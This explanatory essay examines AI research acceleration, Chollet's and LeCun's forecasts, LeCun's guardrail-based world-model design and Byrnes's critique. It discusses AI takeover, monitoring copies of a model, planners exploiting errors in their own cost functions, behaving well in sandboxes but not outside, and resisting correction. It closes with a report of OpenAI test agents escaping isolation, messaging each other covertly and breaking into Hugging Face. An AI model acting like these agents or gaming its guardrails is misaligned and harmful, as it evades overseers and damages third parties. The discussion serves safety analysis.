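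METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, the estimate was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

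*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also lists the conclusion that METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI.) This finding bears most directly on Chollet's argument, but outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

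A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in research labor. Ajeya Cotra (2026), a colleague of the METR team who did not take part in the assessment, works this out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve through better software and through more computing power for training. If the doubling came from software alone, software had to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If experiments and labor matter equally (λ of about 0.5 in the notation above), labor had to increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. Since the easy improvements also run out faster, she estimates about ten times, while Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

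These numbers give Chollet some support, because a tenfold increase in labor that only doubles progress implies severe bottlenecks. But progress did double, even though the growth of computing power had not sped up. Tom Davidson, who studies these feedback loops at the research group Forethought, thinks this rules out the strongest bottleneck theories he has seen economists endorse, in which progress can go no faster than its slowest input allows. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) still thinks a shortage of computing power could become decisive a little later. The value of some algorithms may also become clear only in larger training runs, which would keep software from advancing far ahead of hardware. He moved strongly toward expecting AI to automate AI research soon, but only moderately toward expecting an explosion afterward, which he says "could go either way".

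He also notes that AI did not cause all of the recent speed-up. Some came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever succeeded. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on several measures sped up at about the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. A new method can raise the pace once without starting a self-reinforcing loop. Evidence of a loop would be the pace rising again as AI systems get better at research, and one year of faster progress is too short to show that.

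Thomas Kwa of METR, giving his personal view rather than METR's, has modeled how a bottleneck could arise in an individual researcher's work. If researchers spend half their time writing code and half on everything else, and each project needs both in fixed proportion, then they could at most double their output even if AI made coding instantaneous. They could do better by choosing projects that need more code and less of everything else, but such projects may be less valuable.

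Much of that other work consists of judgment, and AI has so far been weaker at it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measure of time horizons in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this length doubled every four months in METR's original results, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially in the update, which adds much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

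Judging which evaluation is worth building is similar to judging which experiment is worth running. If AI stays weak at this, human judgment will limit research at Anthropic however easy it becomes to produce code, much as Chollet would predict. The weakness may last because reinforcement learning helps least where nobody can quickly check an answer, but models have been improving on hard-to-score tasks too. Either way, Ord cautions against relying on time horizons, because a model could complete tasks of any length in METR's collection and still lack creativity or the ability to learn efficiently.

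### The argument with a date of 2030

Chollet can expect human-level AI sooner and still consistently reject an intelligence explosion. If bottlenecks would stop an AI built in a hundred years from improving itself explosively, they would also stop one built in 2030. He applied the same reasoning to LLMs in May 2024, more than a year before he announced his new estimate. Willison quotes him as saying that a shortage of wordy, low-value papers is not holding research back, and that using LLMs to write a hundred times more of them would slow science down.

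Other parts of the essay fit the new date less well. In 2017 he described superhuman AIs as "developed collectively over centuries". A civilization with centuries to prepare could probably adapt to almost anything, so the essay was reassuring partly because it placed superhuman AI far in the future. He now expects human-level AI within a few years. He might still think superhuman AI is much further away, but then the reassurance depends on a long gap between the two, and he and believers in the explosion disagree about whether there will be one.

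He also wrote that our brains were "never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process". METR's assessment makes this look doubtful. At Anthropic, the amount of thinking available rose sharply and computing power grew no faster than before, yet progress sped up. Chollet could fairly say that Anthropic's people, chips and AI models improved the models together, as his picture of civilization suggests. But even then, a large increase in thinking sped up civilization's self-improvement loop.

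His hopes for program synthesis create a further difficulty, because someone who expects AGI to be small and efficient has less reason than most people to rely on hardware to limit an explosion. Hardware sets the firmest limits, since training a large neural network takes months and an enormous number of chips. If Ndea instead found a human-level AI that was a few thousand lines long and needed little training, a new version might take days to produce instead of months. Searching for better programs could still require huge amounts of computing power, so the bottleneck might just move from training to search.

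### Takeover without an explosion

An explosion would make a takeover easier but may not be necessary. Even if A grows in a straight line, as in the last row of the table, it reaches eight times its starting level after seven years. Chips that could run 100,000 human-level workers at the start could then run 800,000, and any new chips would add more. These workers can work day and night, and they don't have to be smarter than a clever person.

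Chollet's essay gives a reason to take this scenario, Barak's population of average humans, seriously. Chollet argues that power comes from many minds with shared knowledge and tools. A lone AI would lack these, but a million copies with access to the internet, laboratories and one another's work would have them. Barak dislikes talk of AI as a rival species, but he saw "a nontrivial chance" of building a technology that eventually destroys us.

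The danger from such a population would depend largely on whether its members acted together. Yudkowsky says it matters little whether we picture a hundred agents or one, so long as they pursue goals coherently. Copies of one model share any faults from training, so if one has aims its makers did not intend, the others may have them too. But companies can give copies different jobs, have some monitor the rest, and restrict what each can do. A group of human-level systems would also find it harder to hide a plan from people than a superintelligence would.

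Speed could be dangerous even if growth never becomes explosive. Ord considers a constant tenfold speedup in research, which would bring a decade of progress each year. AI capabilities might then advance faster than safety research and public deliberation. Each new model would be a bigger jump from the last, with less chance to learn from moderately dangerous ones, and a company a few months ahead could gain a decisive lead. Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster even without an accelerating loop, and thinks that this is already more than society can handle. Research at Anthropic has become faster, but METR agreed with the company in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, though it thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

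People can also keep some bottlenecks on purpose. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, propose that AI should do research with people instead of replacing them, which would give people a chance to steer at each step. They believe this would be faster as well as safer. If they are wrong about the speed, a company in a race would have a strong incentive to remove people from the research. Ord mentions legal limits on how much capabilities may increase in a month, which would restrain all the competitors in a country at once.

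Chollet's best remaining argument against a takeover of this kind is that growing powers provoke resistance. He gives the example of military empires, which expand themselves until bottlenecks and opponents limit their growth. AI systems that tried to seize power would likewise face governments, armies and probably other AI systems. But several empires conquered much of the known world before anyone stopped them, even though their growth was not exponential.

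## Yann LeCun's estimates from 2023 to 2026

Yann LeCun's forecasts are harder to state precisely than Chollet's. He usually gives a range with no upper end, and he switches between predicting when human-level AI will arrive and predicting when researchers will be able to tell that they are on a good path to it.

Well before ChatGPT, LeCun doubted that human-level AI was near. In a 2019 interview, he compared the remaining problems to mountains. He said researchers could see the first one, getting a machine to learn how the world works by watching it, as babies do, but nobody knew whether there were fifty more behind it.

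### What he said and when

In June 2023, LeCun accepted that AI would surpass human intelligence but thought it would take years if not decades, according to Digital Trends' *AI pioneer says fears of existential threat are overblown*. He was already as dismissive of the danger as he is now, calling an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). That December, he said AGI was clearly more than five years away and that AI would first reach the intelligence of a dog or a cat, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun says he expects AGI "clearly not in the next 5 years"*.

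In March 2024, LeCun gave a longer estimate on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He said a human-level system would need to learn from video, have a large memory, and plan at several levels of detail, among other abilities. Getting them all to work together would take "at least a decade and probably much more", he said, because researchers would run into problems they had not yet seen. But he also said he was more excited about the field's direction than he had been in ten years, and that he hoped to succeed before he had to retire.

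By late 2024 he was saying that human-level AI would come "quite possibly within a decade", and that he did not differ much from Hassabis or from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. *Human-level AI still a decade away, Meta scientist warns*, an undated Digital Watch report from his years at Meta, gives his estimate inconsistently. It begins by putting human-level AI at least a decade away, but ends by saying that it will likely take many years, "if not a full decade", which makes ten years closer to the maximum than the minimum.

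In January 2025 LeCun hoped for a new kind of AI architecture within three to five years. Nicholas Thompson of *The Atlantic* interviewed him at the AI for Good summit on 8 July 2025. The summary of that interview in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025) gives the figure of five to ten years for human-level AI, but LeCun was more guarded in the transcript that follows. He said systems that match or surpass people in nearly every domain might arrive "possibly within the next decade". Five years was the shortest time he could imagine "for at least being on a good path", and he thought it would probably take more than ten, because AI is almost always harder than people expect.

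In a lecture at Brown University on 1 April 2026, Yann LeCun said that "at the very best" researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path, without having reached human-level intelligence (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

Here are the same statements in calendar years.

| When he spoke | What he was dating | Implied date |
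|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Human-level AI | After 2028 |
| March 2024 | Human-level AI | 2034 at the earliest, probably much later |
| Late 2024 | Human-level AI | Quite possibly by 2034 |
| January 2025 | A new architecture | 2028 to 2030 |
| July 2025 | Human-level AI | Possibly by 2035 |
| July 2025 | Being on a good path | 2030 at the earliest, probably after 2035 |
| April 2026 | Being convinced of a good path | 2031 at best |

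LeCun's estimates changed most clearly during 2024, when he went from treating ten years as the minimum for human-level AI to saying it might well arrive within that time. His retreat from that view is harder to see, because his two statements about a good path are almost the same, and the best case moved by less than a year in the nine months between them. The main difference is that in 2025 he also said human-level AI might come within a decade, while at Brown he seems to have left that out and stressed how long it would take.

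Even the change in LeCun's estimate in 2024 may be smaller than it looks. Someone who thinks human-level AI has a 40% chance of arriving within ten years can truthfully say both that it will quite possibly come within a decade and that it will probably take longer. Only LeCun's "much more" in March 2024 is hard to reconcile with an estimate like that.

Comparing LeCun with Hassabis gives somewhat better evidence that LeCun ended up on the cautious side. In 2024 LeCun thought they roughly agreed. By Google's I/O conference in 2026, Hassabis believed that AGI was possible within five years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*. In LeCun's best case, researchers would by then only have become confident of their direction. Some of this gap must come from Hassabis shortening his own estimate, which in January was still five to ten years.

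In July 2026 LeCun called the G in AGI nonsense. He was repeating an old complaint about the word, not retreating further. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes a talk he gave in Paris while he was at Meta, in which he argued that human intelligence is quite specialized, so "general" is the wrong name for a machine that matches it. When he said much the same in December 2025, Hassabis replied that he was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialize somewhat, but thinks a brain could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. LeCun's estimate of when human-level AI will arrive doesn't depend on who is right. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika 2026), he said that people who talk about AGI really mean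 human-level AI, and that he had no doubt machines would reach it some day.

### A dead end for human-level AI

LeCun's version of the off-ramp claim is that LLMs are useful tools but will not lead to human-level AI. In The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), he rejected the idea that more synthetic data, more human instruction and new adjustments to reinforcement learning would bring LLMs to human level.

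His best-known argument compares what an LLM reads with what a child sees. Sina, a Chinese news portal, reported his latest calculation on 30 November 2026. Developers train a large model on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), each of which takes about three bytes to store. That makes 60 to 90 terabytes, or nearly all the publicly available text on the internet. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second, which comes to about 115 terabytes. LeCun rounds both totals to 100 and concludes that text alone will never be enough.

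LeCun's figures have changed over time. His 2024 version used 20 megabytes a second and a smaller body of text, which gave the child dozens of times more data than the text contained. The forum post *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* checked that version and found another estimate of about a tenth of that rate, close to the one he now uses. It added that the real information content of vision is probably orders of magnitude lower. What a child sees barely changes from one second to the next, while text repeats itself much less. People born blind also develop ordinary human intelligence, although LeCun can answer that they learn about the world through touch and hearing.

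The comparison is therefore weak as a measurement, but his conclusion could still be right. Text may leave out a great deal that nobody bothers to write down, such as how a full cup behaves when someone carries it. Video might supply some of this. LeCun told Manyika that many people had tried training the same sort of network on video by cutting frames into small squares and treating each square like a word, and that "it doesn't work that well". So his case depends less on the quantity of data than on whether predicting one piece at a time is a good way to learn from it.

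LeCun's other main argument is about planning. He wants a system to have a world model, which takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the state that would follow. Someone learning to drive beside a cliff does not need to go over the edge to find out what would happen. In Seoul in October 2026, he pointed out that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, while nobody has built a level 5 car, one that can drive itself anywhere a person could (凤凰网, *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026). In his view, an LLM produces its next word without predicting what the word will lead to. It also uses a fixed amount of computation on each word, however hard the question.

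Reasoning models such as o3 weaken this second point, since they can write more steps for a harder question. Some systems also generate many candidate solutions and use another network to pick the best one. LeCun told Manyika that such systems search in a very primitive way and are "no longer pure LLMs". He thinks they should search over abstract representations instead of strings of words.

LeCun's claim that LLMs will not reach human-level intelligence is hard to test. In July 2025, when Thompson asked whether LLMs would never reach human intelligence, LeCun answered that something would, but that people would no longer be able to call it an LLM. If an LLM stops counting as one once it learns to search, no success by such a system could refute him. A more useful claim would be that no system that reasons in words will reach human level, which developers could disprove by building one that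 does.

### JEPA and AMI Labs

LeCun's alternative starts from a difference between words and images. Because an LLM's vocabulary is finite, it can handle uncertainty about the next word by giving every word a probability. Nobody can do this for every possible next frame of a video. If a network has to produce exact pixels and cannot predict whether a person will turn left or right, it tends to produce a blurred average of the two, which is useless for planning.

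He proposes a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, converts each observation into a list of numbers that represents it. Another network, the predictor, takes this list and predicts the list for the next observation. To make a world model, the predictor also needs to know what action the system is considering. If xₜ is the observation at time t, aₜ the action, E the encoder and P the predictor, training tries to make this error small:

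‖P(E(xₜ), aₜ) − E(xₜ₊₁)‖²

The system does not have to reproduce an image, so when a car approaches a junction, the encoder could keep the car's position and speed and ignore the leaves moving on the trees behind it. LeCun compares this to the ideal gas law, which predicts the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume without tracking individual molecules.

The formula has a trivial solution, called collapse, in which the encoder gives the same list of numbers for every observation. The predictor is then always right, but the system has learned nothing. Developers therefore also have to train the encoder to keep as much information as it can. Keeping information conflicts with making accurate predictions when a detail is both important and hard to predict, such as whether a child will run into the road. A driving system should not ignore the child as it ignores the leaves.

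A system with a good world model could plan, even in an unfamiliar situation, by simulating sequences of actions in the model and choosing one that leads to the desired result. For long plans, LeCun wants several levels of prediction. A higher level might predict that taking a train will get a person to another city, while a lower one predicts what happens when that person steps onto the platform.

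It is uncertain how soon any of this could reach human level. LeCun said in 2025 that people had long been trying to get machines to learn about the physical world by predicting video, and that he had worked on it for almost twenty years. Shortly before his March 2024 interview, Meta published V-JEPA, a version of JEPA for video, which he described as a first step. He also said that a few breakthroughs were still needed, and he repeated this to Manyika in 2026.

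In November 2025, after twelve years at Meta, LeCun told its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that he was leaving. His new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, raised a reported $1 billion in its first funding round to build world models (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). Kahn (2026) reports in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* that Meta's decision to concentrate on LLMs contributed to his departure, and that LeCun said his doubts about LLMs had made him unpopular there.

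LeCun now has a financial interest in the failure of LLMs, but that can't explain his doubts about them, which he held for years before he founded AMI Labs. The company also gives him some reason to promise quick results, since investors like them. He made his cautious statement at Brown soon after the company announced its funding, which makes it a little more credible as his real opinion.

### The successes in mathematics and software

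In 2024 LeCun also made a more mathematical argument against LLMs, that their long outputs were bound to go wrong. The software company Lokad summarizes it on its blog. If each word has a probability of at least p of being wrong, the chance of getting n words in a row right is at most (1 − p)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a text of 1,000 words has about a 37% chance of having no mistakes, and a text of 10,000 words has about a 1 in 22,000 chance.

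The calculation is correct, but it matters only if mistakes are permanent. A system that tests its program and fixes the failures can make many mistakes and still finish the job. In 2026 Jarred Sumner ported the software project Bun, about 535,000 lines of code, to another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. A day later the proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. These results would be very hard to explain if errors only accumulated.

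LeCun replies that mathematics and programming are unusually favorable domains. He argued in Seoul that both consist of discrete symbols in fairly predictable sequences, whereas most of what happens in the real world is much harder to predict. He had also told Manyika that a system can rate its own proofs and programs, because a computer can check a proof and run a program. In other domains, people usually have to rate the answers.

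This explains well why progress came first in these two fields, but it combines two reasons with different implications. If automatic checking matters most, LLMs should also improve quickly at anything with a reliable test, which might include controlling a robot in a realistic simulation. If discrete symbols matter most, LLMs should do well at most work that people do by reading and writing, even where nobody can check the answer quickly. Physical skills look hardest in both cases, and the lack of household robots is still LeCun's best evidence.

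But AI research is mostly mathematics and software. LLMs that cannot clear a table might still help researchers find the architecture that LeCun thinks is missing, and METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that they already speed up research there. LeCun could therefore be right that human-level AI needs a different design but overestimate how long it will take to find one. He expects AI to work like a staff of diligent research assistants. If those assistants are good at AI research, that would be a reason to shorten his estimate.

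The off-ramp claim also affects how worried he is. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he said Hinton began to worry about superintelligence because Hinton thinks LLMs are smarter, and more likely to lead to human-level AI, than LeCun does. Thompson suggested that LeCun's optimism came partly from his belief that LLMs could never become all-powerful. LeCun agreed, but immediately turned to his optimism about what AI will eventually be able to do. He also told Fridman that people who call LLMs uncontrollable are right, and that the systems he wants to build instead will be controllable, an assurance that won't apply to LLMs if they reach human level first.

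## LeCun's plan for AI that is safe by design

LeCun says his future systems will be controllable because of their design, which he set out in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT, in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022). The paper is mostly about making machines more capable and contains little about safety. He emphasized safety much more in later talks. According to the transcript on Language Log, he said in Paris that these systems would be safe by design, whereas LLMs depend on fine-tuning for safety.

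### How the system chooses an action

Planning begins with a part called the actor, which proposes a sequence of actions for the world model to simulate. A cost module then scores the predicted states, with higher scores for worse ones. The actor keeps adjusting the sequence to lower the score until it finds a good plan. The system carries out the first step or two, observes the result and plans again. Engineers have long controlled machines this way. The main difference is that LeCun's system learns its world model and part of its cost module.

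The cost has a fixed part and a learned part. Designers write the fixed part, the intrinsic cost, which LeCun compares to pain and hunger. He says it must be immutable, or the system's behavior might drift in a bad direction. The learned part, called the critic, estimates future intrinsic cost so the system doesn't have to simulate everything. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), lecture notes on the proposal, compares changes in the critic to the influence of culture and other people.

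In a talk at MIT, LeCun (2023), in *Objective-Driven AI*, distinguished the task objective, which measures how far the system is from its goal, from guardrail objectives, which are fixed terms meant to ensure safety. The guardrails apply to every predicted state along the way, so a good final result does not excuse harm done in reaching it. A simple version is

total cost = task cost + w × guardrail cost,

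where w is the weight that the guardrail gets.

Suppose a household robot has to carry a pot of hot soup to the table while a toddler plays on the kitchen floor. It can go now, wait until the toddler has left, or leave the soup on the stove. The task cost measures delay, with a large penalty for never serving the soup. Scalding the toddler has a guardrail cost of 500. The world model predicts a 1% chance of this if the robot goes now, so the average guardrail cost of that option is 5.

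| Plan | Task cost | Guardrail cost | Total if w = 1 | Total if w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go now | 2 | 5 | 7 | 52 |
| Wait, then go | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Leave the soup | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

With a weight of 10 the robot waits, as a sensible person would, but with a weight of 1 it risks scalding the toddler to save a few minutes. A guardrail that is only one term in a sum doesn't forbid harm, because a valuable enough task can outweigh it.

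Designers could instead make the robot reject any plan whose guardrail cost exceeds some limit. It then couldn't choose an action it predicted would break the rule, which is the sort of guarantee LeCun wants. They could also have it plan for the worst case instead of the average, an option he mentions. Going now would then have a guardrail cost of 500, and the robot would wait even with a weight of 1. But almost anything can go wrong in the worst case, including leaving soup on a stove, so a strict enough robot would find no acceptable plan.

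### The contrast with fine-tuning

An LLM has no separate step in which it predicts the effects of an answer and checks them against fixed rules. Developers make it safer mainly by fine-tuning. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. LeCun told Manyika that fine-tuning cannot cover the endless range of questions people might ask, and that the model may produce nonsense when asked one its training missed.

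In the MIT talk, he proposed that a chatbot could plan too. It would represent the content of its answer as a list of numbers and adjust them to satisfy guardrails for things like factuality and toxicity. An LLM would then only put the finished plan into words, and he thought RLHF would be unnecessary. He repeated the general argument in February 2026, in a post arguing against Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him and Hinton. In the post, which a personal blog reproduced in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), LeCun wrote that LLMs are unsafe because they lack objectives, while a system of the kind he proposes must obey its guardrails.

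LeCun is right that checking predicted consequences has an advantage over fine-tuning alone. Even if the robot had never encountered a toddler and a pot of soup in the same room, it could still predict the accident and avoid it. But nobody knows how to write a formula for toxicity. Developers would probably have to train a network on human-rated examples, and it would make mistakes on unfamiliar ones just as a fine-tuned LLM does. In the chatbot version, the guardrails also check only the plan, so the LLM could still introduce a falsehood when it writes the answer.

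### Ways the guardrails could fail

A guardrail protects only against the harms it describes. If the robot's guardrail covers only burns, the robot could lock the toddler in the pantry and then serve the soup. This plan might have a task cost of 3 and a guardrail cost of 0, so the robot would choose it over waiting, however heavily the guardrail cost is weighted. The designers could add a rule against this, but only if they anticipated the problem.

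Even a perfect guardrail fails if the world model does not predict the harm. If the toddler is under a blanket and the robot mistakes the blanket for laundry, going now appears to have no guardrail cost. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a Harvard lecture with the same title as the MIT talk, LeCun (2024) listed planning with inaccurate world models among the unsolved problems. The system has to avoid bad plans in situations it doesn't understand well.

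This conflicts with another of his aims. He told Manyika that future AI should estimate how reliable its predictions are and, when unsure what an action will do, take the action and learn from the result. Babies learn about gravity this way by throwing toys off their highchairs. A robot handling hot soup should not experiment like this, so it needs to judge which uncertain actions are safe to try, and it could also get that judgment wrong.

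The critic can also fail. Suppose the robot simulates events only until the pot is on the table. If it leaves the pot near the edge, the toddler may pull it down ten minutes later, and only the critic can account for this. The critic learns from the states and costs stored in the system's memory. If the memory contains nothing like this accident, the critic may not predict it.

The 2022 design weakens the guarantee further by making the weights on the cost terms adjustable. LeCun suggests a high intrinsic cost for wielding dangerous tools, but a robot that cooks has to use a knife, so a part called the configurator can change the weights to suit the task. The terms themselves are immutable, but in the example above, lowering one weight from 10 to 1 was enough to endanger the toddler.

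The system also has a fast mode for practiced skills, in which a trained network goes straight from perception to action without using the world model or the cost. Planning is slow, and the system can plan only one complex task at a time, so a household robot would probably do much of its work in the fast mode. Designers could add a separate check to the fast mode, but the guarantee as LeCun describes it applies only to planned actions.

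Makers of self-driving cars face similar problems and can reduce them by testing. It is harder to tell whether guardrails would work in a system that can do science and invent new technology.

### Byrnes's objection

AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) that nobody knows how to write an intrinsic cost for such a system. (Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intended.) Byrnes shares many of LeCun's assumptions about how human-level AI will work, so his criticism doesn't depend on faith in LLMs.

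He begins with the drives the paper mentions, including hunger, pain and curiosity. An AI that wants to keep its battery charged has a reason to make sure nobody can keep it from the charger. Leaving out hunger would not help much, because an AI that wants to design a better solar cell also has reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off. Curiosity may be impossible to leave out, since the AI might not learn well without it.

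The paper also suggests drives that would make the AI kind, such as a low cost when it perceives joy in people nearby. It does not explain how to build them, so Byrnes guesses that people could rate video frames for how much joy, praise or pain they show. Developers could then train a network to predict the ratings and fix it permanently inside the cost module. But the network might give an excellent score to a room full of people strapped to beds, on morphine and heroin drips, who keep thanking the AI for the drugs.

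Byrnes argues that an AI could settle on such a strange plan because it would in effect be searching for the network's mistakes. If one plan in a million gets far too low a cost by accident, a system that tries a few plans will almost certainly miss it, while one that considers many millions will probably find it and rate it best. The critic has the same weakness when it judges plans unlike anything the AI has done before. A more capable system will have a better world model, so it will make fewer accidental errors like the one with the blanket, but it will also search more widely, so it will be better at finding mistakes in its own guardrails.

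One could object that Byrnes partly made up the design he criticizes, and he admits that he is guessing. A commenter pointed out that the cost module would probably read the world model's representation of a scene instead of the raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might lessen one of the problems, but he wondered how a fixed guardrail could keep working as the representation changes. A list of numbers that once represented someone in pain might represent something else after the world model has learned more.

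Another reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, proposes changes to H-JEPA, the version of JEPA with several levels of prediction. One suggestion in the discussion under Byrnes's post was to let the upper levels of the world model change very little in any five-year period, so that people could keep up. This might work, but the system would lose much of the quick learning that makes LeCun's design attractive.

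Byrnes thinks a suitable intrinsic cost probably exists, because some people are kind and, in his view, their brains work somewhat like LeCun's architecture. But he wants researchers to find it before they build the rest of the architecture. Otherwise, they might learn to make powerful selfish AI before they can make powerful friendly AI to defend against it.

LeCun does not seem to have published a reply to Byrnes. The closest thing is two short answers in the Harvard slides. He says there that researchers will solve alignment by trial and error in sandboxes (closed test environments), and he compares designing objectives to making laws, which people already do for "human and superhuman entities", presumably including companies. Laws do restrain companies, but companies still look for loopholes. Courts and police are also strong enough to enforce the law against companies, and people might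 not have that advantage over a superintelligence.

LeCun wrote on Twitter that alignment would be manageable and less difficult than many claim, but that this was speculation until someone had a design for human-level AI. He is right that nobody can settle the question yet, but this uncertainty counts against a risk estimate near zero as much as against a very high one.

### The wish to dominate

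LeCun also answers fears of takeover by arguing, as he did with Zador in 2019, that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate. In the Harvard slides, he adds that the two do not go together even among humans, and that AI will not be a species competing with us because we will design its goals. The standard answer is still Bostrom's argument that power helps with most goals. Byrnes quotes Russell's version of it, "you can't fetch the coffee when you're dead". LeCun's point does rule out one bad reason for fear, the idea that anything intelligent must want to rule. But if power is useful for almost any task, people still need guardrails that stop the AI from seeking it, and this argument gives no reason to expect those guardrails to work.

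### The comparison with jet engines

In June 2023 LeCun told the BBC that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Neither technology existed when the question was asked, and engineers later made turbojets extremely reliable. According to Digital Watch, he made a similar comparison with airplane safety in his 2025 interview with Thompson.

The turbine comparison is a fair answer to anyone who demands a complete safety plan today. In 1930, engineers could not have listed all the ways a turbine would fail. Similarly, Byrnes had to guess at details of LeCun's design that nobody had worked out.

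But jet travel became safe partly through crashes. In January 1954 a Comet, the first jet airliner, broke up over the Mediterranean. The airline grounded its Comets, engineers made dozens of changes, and flights resumed in March. About two weeks later another Comet broke up, because none of the changes had fixed the real cause, metal fatigue in the cabin. Investigators confirmed the cause by submerging a fuselage in water and pressurizing it repeatedly until it failed. The two crashes killed 56 people, but others were left to investigate and could keep the planes grounded.

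Nobody could do this after a takeover, so LeCun's method works only if weaker systems first fail in small ways that reveal what would go wrong with stronger ones. He has some reason to expect this, since he thinks AI will reach the level of a cat or a dog before that of a human. Researchers could learn from a cat-level robot that its world model mistakes children for laundry, but not whether its guardrails would stop it from manipulating people, because it wouldn't be able to manipulate them in the first place.

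Unlike a jet engine, an AI with a good world model could also predict what its testers will do if it misbehaves, and plan around them. If its guardrails are faulty, the plan with the lowest cost may be to behave well in the sandbox and differently outside. Trial and error also requires people to replace faulty guardrails. Bostrom argues that agents tend to protect their goals, so an AI that minimizes its current cost function has a reason to prevent this. LeCun could add a guardrail against resisting correction, but that guardrail would have to work from the start.

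Testing and redesign also take time, and LeCun's more cautious dates would leave room for many rounds of both. Someone who accepted his safety argument but expected human-level AI by 2030, as Chollet does, would have to believe a few years were enough. So the jet engine comparison relies partly on human-level AI being far off, though it would still have some force otherwise.

### The evidence so far

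No system released in 2025 or 2026 appears to show that the design is safe at scale. In June 2025, while LeCun was still at Meta, the company released a world model called V-JEPA 2. Robot arms used it to plan how to pick up and move unfamiliar objects, and Meta reported success rates of 65% to 80%. The system chose actions only by how close their predicted result came to a picture of the goal, so these trials tested planning and not guardrails.

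In late May 2026, researchers close to LeCun released preprints that supported the theory behind JEPA but showed that current world models are brittle, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). Brittleness matters for safety because the guardrails depend on those models' predictions.

LeCun's case for his design therefore compares a proposal with products that people use every day. The faults of LLMs, including the misbehavior of LLM agents, are well known partly because so many people have had the chance to find them. Nobody has yet tested a capable planner with guardrails in the same way, and outsiders may not learn much from AMI Labs for now. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch article from September, names the company as an example of this secrecy. LeCun told Manyika that an advance isn't research if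 nobody publishes it, because "you can fool yourself".

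## Why skeptics discount misbehaviour by language models

In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's LLMs broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This was the worst misbehavior OpenAI has found in its own models. LeCun isn't worried about it. He thinks that careless engineering caused the break-in and that LLMs will never become human-level AI.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

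OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well models can attack software. Each task gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which it has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs are impossible to attack in the intended way, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. The company launched tens of thousands of agents without all the safeguards it uses in its public products, because it wanted to see what the models could do. It intended each agent to work alone, with no access to the internet.

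About 1,200 of the agents found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal service. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. The agents divided up the work, and one handed out hundreds of assignments. They also reached the internet, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, where they ran their own code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

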